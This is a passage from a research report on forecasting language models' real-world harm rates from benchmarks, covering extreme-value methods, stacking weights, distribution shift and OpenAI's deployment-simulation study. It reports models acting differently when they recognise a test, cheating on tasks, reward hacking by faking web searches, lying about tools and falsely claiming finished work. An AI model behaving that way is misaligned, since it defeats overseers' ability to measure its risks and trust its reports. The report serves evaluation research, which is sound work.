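Jones and colleagues estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has a harm probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a harm probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it should shrink by another third each time the requests become ten times rarer. One request in 100,000 would then have a harm probability above 1.7%. If the second measurement had been $10^{-5}$, the prediction would be 0.03%, so a tenfold error in that measurement changes the forecast about fiftyfold.

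The extreme-value method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most of these experiments, this was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

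The highest probability is not a harm rate, but Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance $P$ of at least one harmful response when each of $n$ requests gets one answer. If the requests are independent draws from the same mix, this converts to a rate:

$$R=\frac{-\log(1-P)}{n}$$

A 5% chance of any harm in 100,000 requests corresponds to a rate of about one in two million. Forecasts of $P$ from 1,000 requests were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

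None of these forecasts covered a sample more than 1,000 times larger than the test sample, and the test requests always came from the same distribution as the ones to be predicted. Angell and colleagues similarly used their estimates for 30% of a set of reworded harmful requests to predict the highest harm probability in the other 70%, with good results. A developer would have to apply such forecasts only to the dangerous share of traffic, and would need test requests that resemble the requests in that share.

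## Testing whether benchmark-fitted weights hold in deployment

The intervals in the last section cover errors from sampling and fitting, but they mostly leave out the possibility that a kind of prompt is more or less dangerous in deployment than on the benchmark. Fitting the weights more carefully doesn't protect against this, so a developer has to test for it separately.

### Three sources of error

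Let $h_b(x)$ be the chance of harm given features $x$ on the benchmark, and $h_q(x)$ the same chance in deployment. The developer forecasts with an assumed traffic mix $\hat q(x)$, while the true mix is $q(x)$. The error in the forecast harm rate is then exactly

$$\hat R-R=\underbrace{\sum_x \hat q\,(p-h_b)}_{\text{fitting error}}+\underbrace{\sum_x \hat q\,(h_b-h_q)}_{\text{behaviour change}}+\underbrace{\sum_x (\hat q-q)\,h_q}_{\text{traffic error}}$$

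The intermediate terms cancel, so the identity holds for any forecast $p(x)$, good or bad.

In the example with plain and adversarial prompts, the prompt-dependent weights had no fitting error and gave a forecast of 0.40%. Suppose adversarial prompts lead to harm 35% of the time in deployment, compared with 20% on the benchmark. Then suppose they also make up 2% of traffic, rather than the 1% the developer assumed. The errors are in percentage points.

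| Deployment | True rate | Fitting error | Behaviour change | Traffic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as assumed | 0.40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35% harm on adversarial prompts | 0.55% | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| The same, and twice as many such prompts | 0.90% | 0 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The split in the last row depends on our choice of mix for averaging the behaviour change. If we use the true mix instead of the assumed one, the behaviour change becomes −0.30 and the traffic error becomes −0.20, but the total stays the same.

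The stacking weights affect the estimate only through $p(x)$, so better weights can reduce only the fitting error. Reweighting doesn't help with behaviour change either, because it gives every adversarial prompt on the benchmark the same density ratio, and 20% of the responses to those prompts are harmful whatever the ratio is. The held-out score, the effective sample size and the match between weighted features and traffic would all be the same whether the harm rate on adversarial prompts in deployment were 20%, 35% or 2%.

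Fitting the weights more closely to the benchmark can increase the total error. Suppose a third candidate, based on earlier production data, correctly forecasts a 35% harm rate for adversarial prompts in deployment. The rate in the benchmark labels is 20%, so stacking gives all the weight to candidate B, which forecasts 20%, and none to the third candidate.

The weights and the level of the forecast can also fail separately. Suppose the only candidates are the original two, A at 5% and B at 20%. If the true figure is 35%, the best weight on B is still 1, because no mixture of the two comes closer, but the resulting forecast of 20% is too low. If the true figure is 8%, the best weight on B falls to 0.2. A test of transfer should therefore check both whether the weights are still the best ones and whether the combined forecast has the right level.

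### Features that leave out what matters

A language model has only its input to go on. If a tester and a user send exactly the same text, with the same system prompt, tools and settings, the chance of a harmful response is the same. So unless the developer changes the model or the product after testing, behaviour change has to come from differences between prompts that the features don't record. Writing $u$ for everything the features omit,

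$$h_b(x)-h_q(x)=\sum_u \big[b(u\mid x)-q(u\mid x)\big]\,h(x,u)$$

where $b(u\mid x)$ and $q(u\mid x)$ are the shares of each $u$ among benchmark and traffic prompts with features $x$.

Wording is one such omission. In the rewording experiment, Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways. The open model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". For Qwen2.5-7B, the same change raised the chance from 1 in 5,000 to 45%.

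These are the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, so most changes of wording matter less. But a few such wordings can account for most of the average harm rate. If one wording in 26 leads to harm 19% of the time and the others almost never do, the average is 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the rate for the original question. A benchmark with only the original wording would miss this, even if it matched traffic exactly in topic, language, length and number of turns.

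Selection by testers causes the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose 1% of users' prompts in some group have a property that makes the model fail half the time, and the rest are harmless. If testers collected known failures until 40% of the benchmark prompts in that group had the property, the failure rate would be 20% on the benchmark but 0.5% in traffic. An analyst who doesn't know about the property would forecast 40 times the actual harm rate for that group.

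A developer can sometimes detect missing features without deployment traffic. If two benchmarks contain prompts with the same measured features, but 2% of responses are harmful on one and 20% on the other, the features must omit something that affects harm, unless the graders or settings differ. Similar harm rates are weaker evidence that no important feature is missing, because both benchmarks may share a bias that is absent from traffic.

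### Recognising a test and acting on it

Signs that a prompt comes from a test are also part of $u$. To measure how visible these signs are, Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each conversation was a test. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of the conversations in every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The cues mentioned in their reasoning were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The production conversations mislabelled as tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

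This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about being tested unprompted. Williams and colleagues also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation. They found them in 1.2–26.8% of samples from alignment evaluations, 0.018% of production samples and no samples from capability evaluations. The comparison covered tests of scheming, reward hacking, coding and question answering. It did not include OpenAI's selected prompts on hate, self-harm and similar content, which come from real conversations and may be harder to recognise as tests. The nearly 100% figure may therefore not apply to the evaluations most useful for forecasting these harms.

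Some models that appear to recognize evaluations are only responding to the format of the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models could tell evaluation conversations from real ones. One version of Gemma 2 had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary examples, but only 0.508, about the same as guessing, when format was varied independently of purpose and so no longer showed which prompts were evaluations.

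A model's ability to recognize a test matters for a harm forecast only if it changes what the model does. Nayan and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to 200 harmful requests and sending them to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both sentences reduced average compliance, with a difference of only one percentage point between them. The effects were much larger in some individual models, which complied up to 44 points less often after one of these sentences.

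In a separate experiment on one small reasoning model, Nayan and colleagues presented 2,587 tasks as either real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was hypothetical, but compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Ambiguous answers made up most of the difference. A developer who estimated harm from refusals would therefore find a much larger framing effect than one who counted compliance.

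A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it recognises the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations, where agents working on long tasks ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the evaluations, so a forecast based on those evaluations would have overstated the risk. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its objective changed their success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect objectives moved it in opposite directions. The gap between evaluation and production was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect objective. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly argues that different beliefs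 about a test affect behaviour differently, so developers should report them separately.

Other results suggest that models behave better when tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't clearly conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. But a forecast for Fable 5.2 would be about five times too low for this kind of cheating if it relied on tests as obvious as the labelled version and users' tasks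 resembled the unlabelled one.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activations instead of its prompt. The FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment like this from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When features associated with fake or suspicious content were suppressed, the model less often mentioned that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%, and a 2026 study that found that stated test awareness had little effect on behaviour.

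Test awareness could therefore bias a forecast in either direction. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that a model may try to pass the test, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. Developers' own reports don't resolve this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of audit transcripts received a score meaning that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. Without such an estimate, a developer cannot correct a forecast for test awareness.

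Adding test recognition to the prompt features would only replace the problem of behaviour change with a lack of overlap, because almost none of the evaluation conversations in OpenAI's comparison passed for real traffic. Using the model's own statements to measure test recognition would be even worse. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could partly distinguish test prompts from real ones using the activations of six open models. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that the model recognised the test, and the internal signal for individual prompts was only weakly related to what the model wrote.

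### Traffic that the benchmark does not cover

For a kind of prompt that never appears on the benchmark, $h_b(x)$ has no data behind it, and the forecast comes entirely from the shape of the fitted formula. Suppose every benchmark conversation has between one and ten turns, and consider two regressions for the log-odds of harm, with $t$ the number of turns:

$$-8+0.1\,t\qquad\text{and}\qquad-8+0.05\,t$$

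At ten turns, the two formulas predict harm rates of 0.091% and 0.055%. In 10,000 such conversations, the expected number of harmful responses is about nine under one formula and five or six under the other, which is too small a difference to show reliably which is right. At 60 turns, they predict 12% and 0.7%. Prompt-dependent weights have the same weakness, because a weight whose log-odds rise with the number of turns will approach 1 in long conversations, even if nobody has checked either candidate at that length.

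Tools are harder to cover than length because the model's behaviour depends on what the tools return. Williams and colleagues describe a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A benchmark without a browser would contain no instances of this behaviour, so no combination of candidates fitted to that benchmark could forecast its rate.

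A developer can extend coverage by having another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Shown one real and one simulated continuation, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these aids.

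This works for tools with past conversations to replay. A new tool or product feature has none, and may attract requests that users never made before. Williams and colleagues caution that their results on successive GPT-5 models are not evidence of robustness to such abrupt changes. For a new feature, it seems more honest to report a range based on a small trial release than to extrapolate from the formula.

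### Good ranking with the wrong level

A forecast can still rank prompts well after the prompt distribution shifts, even when its probabilities become badly wrong. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect harmful requests from a language model's internal attention patterns, then tested it on other kinds of prompts. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency.

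| Test prompts | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training prompts | 0.985 | 0.045 |
| English round-trip translations | 0.987 | 0.041 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 |
| French translations | 0.778 | 0.232 |
| Chinese translations | 0.802 | 0.247 |
| WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts | 0.850 | 0.366 |

On WildJailbreak, the classifier still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 85% of the time, but its probabilities were off by an average of 37 percentage points. A harm rate is an average of probabilities, so a loss of calibration affects it directly. However, the classifier predicts whether a request is harmful, not whether the response will be, and harmful requests were common in the training data. The result is evidence about how scores transfer in general, but not about how large an error to expect in a harm rate.

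Recalibrating on benchmark data does not reliably fix the problem. When Luo and colleagues recalibrated, the calibration error fell from 0.045 to 0.009 on prompts from the original source, and it also fell on five of the shifted sets. But it rose from 0.041 to 0.171 on the round-trip translations, where the classifier had been working well. A developer may not notice the problem from the forecasts. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which a change in the inputs reduced safety classifiers' AUROC from 0.85 to chance level but lowered their average confidence by only 14%.

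If the ranking holds, the developer can keep the pattern across prompts and estimate only one new constant from graded traffic, as with the intercept described earlier. Ten harmful responses would be enough to estimate the overall level to within about a third, but far too few to refit the weights. The developer first has to check the ranking, because it doesn't always hold. When Luo and colleagues encoded both harmful and harmless requests in base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters, the AUROC fell to 0.51.

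### Tests of transfer, from weakest to strongest

The available tests differ in which of the three errors they can detect.

| Test | Fitting error | Behaviour change | Traffic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare features of benchmark and traffic prompts | No | No | Yes, with current traffic |
| Hold out groups of prompts | Yes | Only between groups | No |
| Hold out a whole benchmark | Yes | Only between benchmarks | No |
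| Grade replayed traffic | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Grade traffic after release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Comparing features** of benchmark and deployment conversations needs no labels, so a developer should do it first. If, for example, 8% of traffic has more than 40 turns and the benchmark has no conversations that long, that is enough reason to distrust the forecast for that 8%. A close match shows only that the measured features agree.

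**Holding out groups of prompts.** The developer leaves out one topic, language or conversation type at a time, refits the candidates and weights on the rest, and forecasts the harm rate in the missing group. Variants of one request have to stay on the same side of the split, as they do when fitting the weights. Angell and colleagues split their rewordings at random when predicting risk on unseen requests, so nearly every request would appear on both sides, and their good results are weak evidence about new requests. Luo and colleagues avoided this by splitting the original prompts before creating any variants.

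Prompt format can also make this test misleading. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful requests, their classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85–0.89 because the encoding revealed which requests were harmful. When they encoded the harmless requests too, performance fell to chance. The same could happen on a safety benchmark whose dangerous prompts all follow a red-team template and whose harmless prompts are ordinary chat. A regression could learn to detect the template and still pass every held-out test within that benchmark.

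**Holding out a whole benchmark** is a harder test because benchmarks differ in who wrote the prompts, how they chose them and what the prompts look like. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which testing on the same sources used for training overstated the AUROC of safety detectors by 8.0–16.5 points. The developer has to remove the held-out benchmark's candidate forecast as well as its labels, because that forecast was fitted to those labels.

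The errors give a rough idea of how far a forecast can miss. Suppose a developer holds out five benchmarks in turn, and the observed harm rates are 0.5, 0.8, 1.3, 2 and 4 times the forecasts. If the logarithms of these ratios follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for a sixth benchmark runs from about a ninth of the forecast to 15 times the forecast. This interval may be too narrow for deployment, because all six benchmarks are tests. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently on them may do so on every benchmark, so the held-out errors could be small even if the error in deployment is large.

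Only labelled responses to real prompts directly test whether weights fitted on benchmarks hold in deployment. Before release, this means running the new model on past conversations, which removes most of the artificial cues that it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their production values. Replayed conversations can still differ from production in their tools and software, a difference OpenAI has measured separately, and they cannot reveal changes in what users ask.

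The number of responses to grade depends on which prompts the developer samples. In the two-kind example, a random sample of traffic needs about 15,000 graded responses for an 80% chance of detecting that the true rate is 0.55% instead of 0.40%. If the developer suspects adversarial prompts and grades only those, about 62 responses are enough to distinguish 35% from 20%. Finding them means classifying about 6,200 prompts, but the other responses don't need grading. If the true rate on adversarial prompts is 35%, the 62 responses would contain about 22 harmful ones, compared with a forecast of 12. They would also favour candidate B over candidate A by about 23 units of log score, so the developer would learn that the weights still hold but the forecast level is too low.

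A sample of only adversarial prompts would miss a rise in harm on plain prompts. If the harm rate on plain prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.35%, the overall rate would also rise to about 0.55%. Detecting that change takes about 8,400 graded responses to plain prompts. A sensible sample therefore includes extra adversarial prompts and a large random selection of other prompts.

Outside auditors can run a weaker version of this test with public conversations. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected from ChatGPT users in 2023 and 2024, and had three newer models answer the last message in each. The resulting harm rates differed from production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic. Although the prompts are old and involve few of today's tools, they come from real users.

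### Why unlabelled prompts cannot certify transfer

A statistic computed from users' prompts can't replace grading, as Afrin and Shihab's example of two possible worlds, described earlier, shows. Adversarial prompts in traffic lead to harm 20% of the time in one world and 35% in the other, but the benchmark labels and traffic prompts are identical in both. Any check computed from those data that accepts a correct forecast in one world will therefore accept the same forecast in the other, where it is wrong.

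A well-known bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, published in 2010 in *A theory of learning from different domains*, shows where the missing information lies. For a classifier $f$ that gives yes-or-no answers,

$$\text{error}_q(f)\;\le\;\text{error}_b(f)+\tfrac12\,d(b,q)+\lambda$$

The distance $d$ measures how well classifiers of the same type can tell the two sets of prompts apart, and an analyst can estimate it from unlabelled prompts. The constant $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type could achieve on both sets, so estimating it requires labels from both. If the same kind of prompt is usually safe on the benchmark and usually harmful in traffic, $\lambda$ is large even when $d$ is zero. For safety tests, $d$ may also be close to its maximum of 2, because tests are easy to distinguish from traffic. The bound is then above 100%, so any error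 rate satisfies it.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Their method often estimates accuracy on unlabelled data well, but they also proved that estimating accuracy this way is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new data. Any method that works must therefore rely on assumptions about how the data changed.

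The limit applies to prompts without graded responses. A developer who can run the new model on real prompts can have a model grader label the responses. For common harms, the main obstacle is therefore access to the prompts, which outside auditors most often lack, rather than the cost of labelling.

### Why the weights might transfer anyway

The best argument that the weights will transfer starts with the model, which is the same in the benchmark and in deployment. If the benchmark is a sample of real users' prompts, chosen without regard to whether models failed on them, and the product uses the same system prompt and tools, most of the known causes of behaviour change disappear. The remaining one is that users' requests change. The WildChat result suggests that this may be tolerable for chat, since prompts at least a year older than the models still gave rates within a factor of two or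 three of those in deployment, on average.

The weights also depend on fewer things staying constant than the forecast does. The right weights depend on which candidate is closer to the truth for each kind of prompt, so they often barely change when the level of harm changes moderately. If harm rises by a similar factor everywhere, a constant estimated from a small graded sample corrects most of the forecast's error. In several of the studies above, telling a model it was being tested had little average effect on how often it did harm.

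Most safety benchmarks do not meet these conditions, because the selection that makes them useful for finding weaknesses also makes them unrepresentative. The evidence on test awareness may also go out of date quickly. In peralice's experiment, mentioning the benchmark reduced cheating by 4 points for one Claude model and by 27 for its successor. A developer who confirmed that the weights transferred for one release would have to test them again for the next.

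## Scoring the forecast after release and against simpler methods

Repeating the transfer test at every release is informative only if the developer fixes each forecast before seeing the outcome. Afterwards, the developer could defend many choices of grader, category and counting period, and some of them will make the forecast look better than it was. Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be forecasts that are scored after release, and their study of deployment simulation is the closest published example. It compares replayed conversations with two simpler methods. It doesn't test stacking, but it reports enough figures for a small test of it.

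### Freezing the forecast

Before release, the developer should write down the harm categories, the grader's prompt for each, the slice of traffic, the measurement window, a forecast for every category, the scoring rule and the simpler methods the forecast must beat. For a stacked forecast, it should also freeze the candidate forecasts, the weights and the assumed traffic mix. After release, it can average the frozen $p(x)$ over the prompts that arrived, which shows how much of any forecast error came from the assumed traffic mix.

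The developer also needs to keep the software that produced the forecast. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed its simulation pipeline so much that the forecasts and the production rates were no longer fully comparable.

The most important baseline is the previous model's harm rate in production, which takes no extra work to use once somebody has measured it. Evaluators should also compare the stacked forecast with its best single candidate, an equal-weight average of the candidates, and a stack with constant weights. If prompt-dependent weights beat the previous model's rate but not constant weights, the extra coefficients have not improved the forecast.

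A fixed list of categories leaves out harms that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues therefore also forecast that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur above a certain rate. They assumed that their audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 such behaviours. To keep the total chance of a miss below 5%, each behaviour may have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. That requires an expected count of about 20 in the 700,000 sampled items, or a rate of 2.9 per 100,000. The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found nothing new. The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least 10 times. The only evidence for it is one fairly common behaviour that the audit would have caught in an earlier model.

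### Choosing the score

Williams and colleagues used the log score for their main tests, but elsewhere they mostly report how many times too high or too low a forecast was. The two measures can rank errors very differently, as three of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show. Rates are per 100,000 turns, and the last column is the log score lost relative to a perfect forecast.

| Category | Forecast | Realised | Too low by a factor of | Log score lost per 100,000 turns |
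|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 105 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 73 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The log score depends on the number of responses, so common harms dominate any total across categories. An error of a factor of 3.5 in the extremism rate barely changes that total, although a developer may care far more about extremism than about fabricated facts. Factor errors weight every category equally, but they are very noisy for rare harms and need an adjustment when a count is zero. It seems best to register both measures in advance, along with any extra weight for severe categories.

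Because of chance, even a perfect forecast won't match the realised count exactly. In its newer system cards, OpenAI plots the range that would contain 90% of errors if the simulated and real rates were equal. Errors inside that range are not good evidence against a forecast.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation study

Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from the previous model by cutting each one off after one of the user's messages and having the new model write the next response. They simulated only one response per conversation because simulating several had not noticeably improved the estimates in early tests.

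The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Of its 20 categories, 11 are disallowed content. The rest are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI has tests made of selected hard prompts for only nine of the 11 disallowed-content categories and none of the others.

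The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, leaving the categories, window, hypotheses and tests unchanged. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so OpenAI made the second set without knowing them, though not entirely before the release.

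The team then found two mistakes. One was in the code for the forecasts from selected hard prompts, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. The other was a transcription error in the registration, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error made the previous rate look like a much worse forecast than it was.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | $p$, simulation against previous rate | $p$, simulation against selected hard prompts |
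|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

These $p$-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, each category's difference in score is as likely to favour one as the other. With nine categories there are 512 ways to assign the signs, and 24 of them favour simulation at least as strongly as the observed signs do, so $p$ is 24/512, or 0.047. Williams and colleagues caution that the result is not confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

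Simulation did not improve on the previous rate overall. It had the better log score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Three categories largely determined that average. Per 100,000 turns, simulation's log score was 100 units lower than the previous rate's on fabricated facts, 57 lower on calculator hacking, and 97 higher on lying about tools. Over all 20 categories it was 65 lower, so leaving out fabricated facts would have reversed the result. The transcription error was also in the fabricated facts category and accounts for almost the entire change in $p$ from 0.20 to 0.66.

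Simulation did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. OpenAI made these predictions by comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's. In the 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the selected hard prompts in seven (54%). These cases come from all three releases, although the announcement of the study attributes them to GPT-5.4 alone. Three of the hard prompts' six failures were for extremism, where every model had a perfect test score, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of 10 cases and the hard prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

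Williams and colleagues also report that simulation beat the previous rate in eight of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Grouping categories by how much they changed favors simulation in the first group, because the previous rate is a forecast of no change and so does badly where the change was large. A developer doesn't know before release which categories these will be.

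The forecast rates were usually close to the realised rates. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times across all the forecasts, with the worst errors roughly 10 times larger. On a log scale, the correlation between forecast and realised rates was 0.91. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some harms are about 100 times as common as others in every release, and any method that gets the order roughly right will have a high correlation. The correlation calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 categories is 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

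### Environment errors and changed prompts

The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, the fake browser searches described earlier. To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues used their second run of GPT-5.4, on conversations from its own deployment. Let $F$ be the original forecast, based on GPT-5.2's conversations, $S$ the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and $R$ the production rate. Then

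$$\log\frac{R}{F}=\underbrace{\log\frac{R}{S}}_{\text{environment}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{S}{F}}_{\text{changed prompts}}$$

The environment term compares simulation and reality on the same traffic, so it captures differences in software, tools and settings. The other term keeps the model and the simulation fixed and changes only the conversations. The terms can cancel, so if the simulated environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

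The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of 21 for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the simulated responses with different software from that used in production, and say they have since fixed this. Some of the problem evidently remained, because when OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic with GPT-5.5, the median error was still a factor of 1.5 and several categories were off by more than chance would explain.

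The term for changed prompts measures covariate shift almost directly, because the same model answers both sets of conversations in the same environment. The effect is moderate, at most 2.5 times. In this case, a developer would gain more from making the simulation realistic than from estimating density ratios between one release's traffic and the next. Using the most recent conversations might reduce the effect, since OpenAI drew on a long window and later concluded that recent data might have been better.

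But this result comes from two sets of ordinary ChatGPT conversations a few months apart. It doesn't suggest that covariate shift is small between a safety benchmark and traffic, where the mix of prompts differs far more.

The WildChat replays described earlier used prompts that were further from current use, and they had larger errors than replays of recent private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. It found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. The errors were about 37 times larger in six categories related to work with tools, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have completed work, and WildChat contains little of that kind of use. In about two thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote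 at most two messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

### A stacking test across three releases

The study's tables allow a test of whether combining forecasts would have helped. The two candidates are the simulated rate $s_c$ and the previous model's production rate $r_c$ for each category $c$. The test uses the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures for all three releases, apart from extremism, whose rates are too low to be reliable. The combined forecast is a weighted average on the log scale:

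$$\log p_c=w\log s_c+(1-w)\log r_c$$

If $y_c$ is the realised rate, the least-squares weight on simulation is

$$w=\frac{\sum_c d_c\,t_c}{\sum_c d_c^2},\qquad d_c=\log\frac{s_c}{r_c},\quad t_c=\log\frac{y_c}{r_c}$$

Here $d_c$ is the simulated change and $t_c$ is the actual change. For hate in GPT-5.1, the previous rate was 11.4, the simulated rate 20.2 and the actual rate 38.0, so $d_c$ is 0.57 and $t_c$ is 1.20. The rate moved in the predicted direction but about twice as far, which pushes the weight above 1.

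The table gives the weight that was best in hindsight for each release. The typical error is the root-mean-square error on the log scale, converted back to a factor. The last column uses a third method, explained below.

| Release | Best weight on simulation | Typical error, simulation | Typical error, previous rate | Typical error, previous rate times simulated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1 (cut from 1.34) | 1.53× | 2.13× | 1.60× |
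| GPT-5.2 | 0.03 | 2.37× | 1.51× | 2.26× |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.87 | 1.40× | 1.50× | 1.29× |

The best weight varies from one end of the range to the other. For GPT-5.2, simulation predicted falls in seven of the eight categories, but most of the several large falls it predicted did not happen. It forecast that the self-harm rate would fall from 5.5 to 1.3 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 5.0. If OpenAI replayed about 200,000 conversations, a forecast of 1.3 corresponds to only two harmful responses.

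Even with the best weight chosen in hindsight, mixing the two candidates gives the same typical error at each release, to two decimal places, as using the better candidate alone. The useful decision was which candidate to use, and the better one changed from release to release.

A real forecast can use only earlier releases. Fitting one weight to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 together gives 0.39, which can be applied to GPT-5.4. The second column below averages the absolute log errors instead of squaring them, so a single large miss affects the result less.

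| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Typical error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Previous rate | 1.50× | 1.41× |
| Fitted constant weight, 0.39 | 1.43× | 1.37× |
| Equal weights | 1.42× | 1.37× |
| Simulation | 1.40× | 1.32× |
| Two fitted weights | 1.37× | 1.33× |

The fitted constant weight predicts better than the previous rate, worse than simulation alone, and no better than equal weights. Adding extremism to the fit doubles the weight to about 0.78. Nearly all of the increase comes from GPT-5's extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000, which can hardly be based on more than one or two cases. Any weight from about 0.75 to 1 gives a typical error of 1.40 times on the eight categories, so including extremism would have improved the forecast, but only by luck.

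In the last row, the weight depends on whether simulation predicts at least a 1.5-fold change from the previous rate, which the developer knows before release. On the first two releases, the best weight is 0.35 for predicted changes that large and 0.93 for smaller ones. A lower weight for large changes is plausible because an extreme simulated rate is more likely to be an error.

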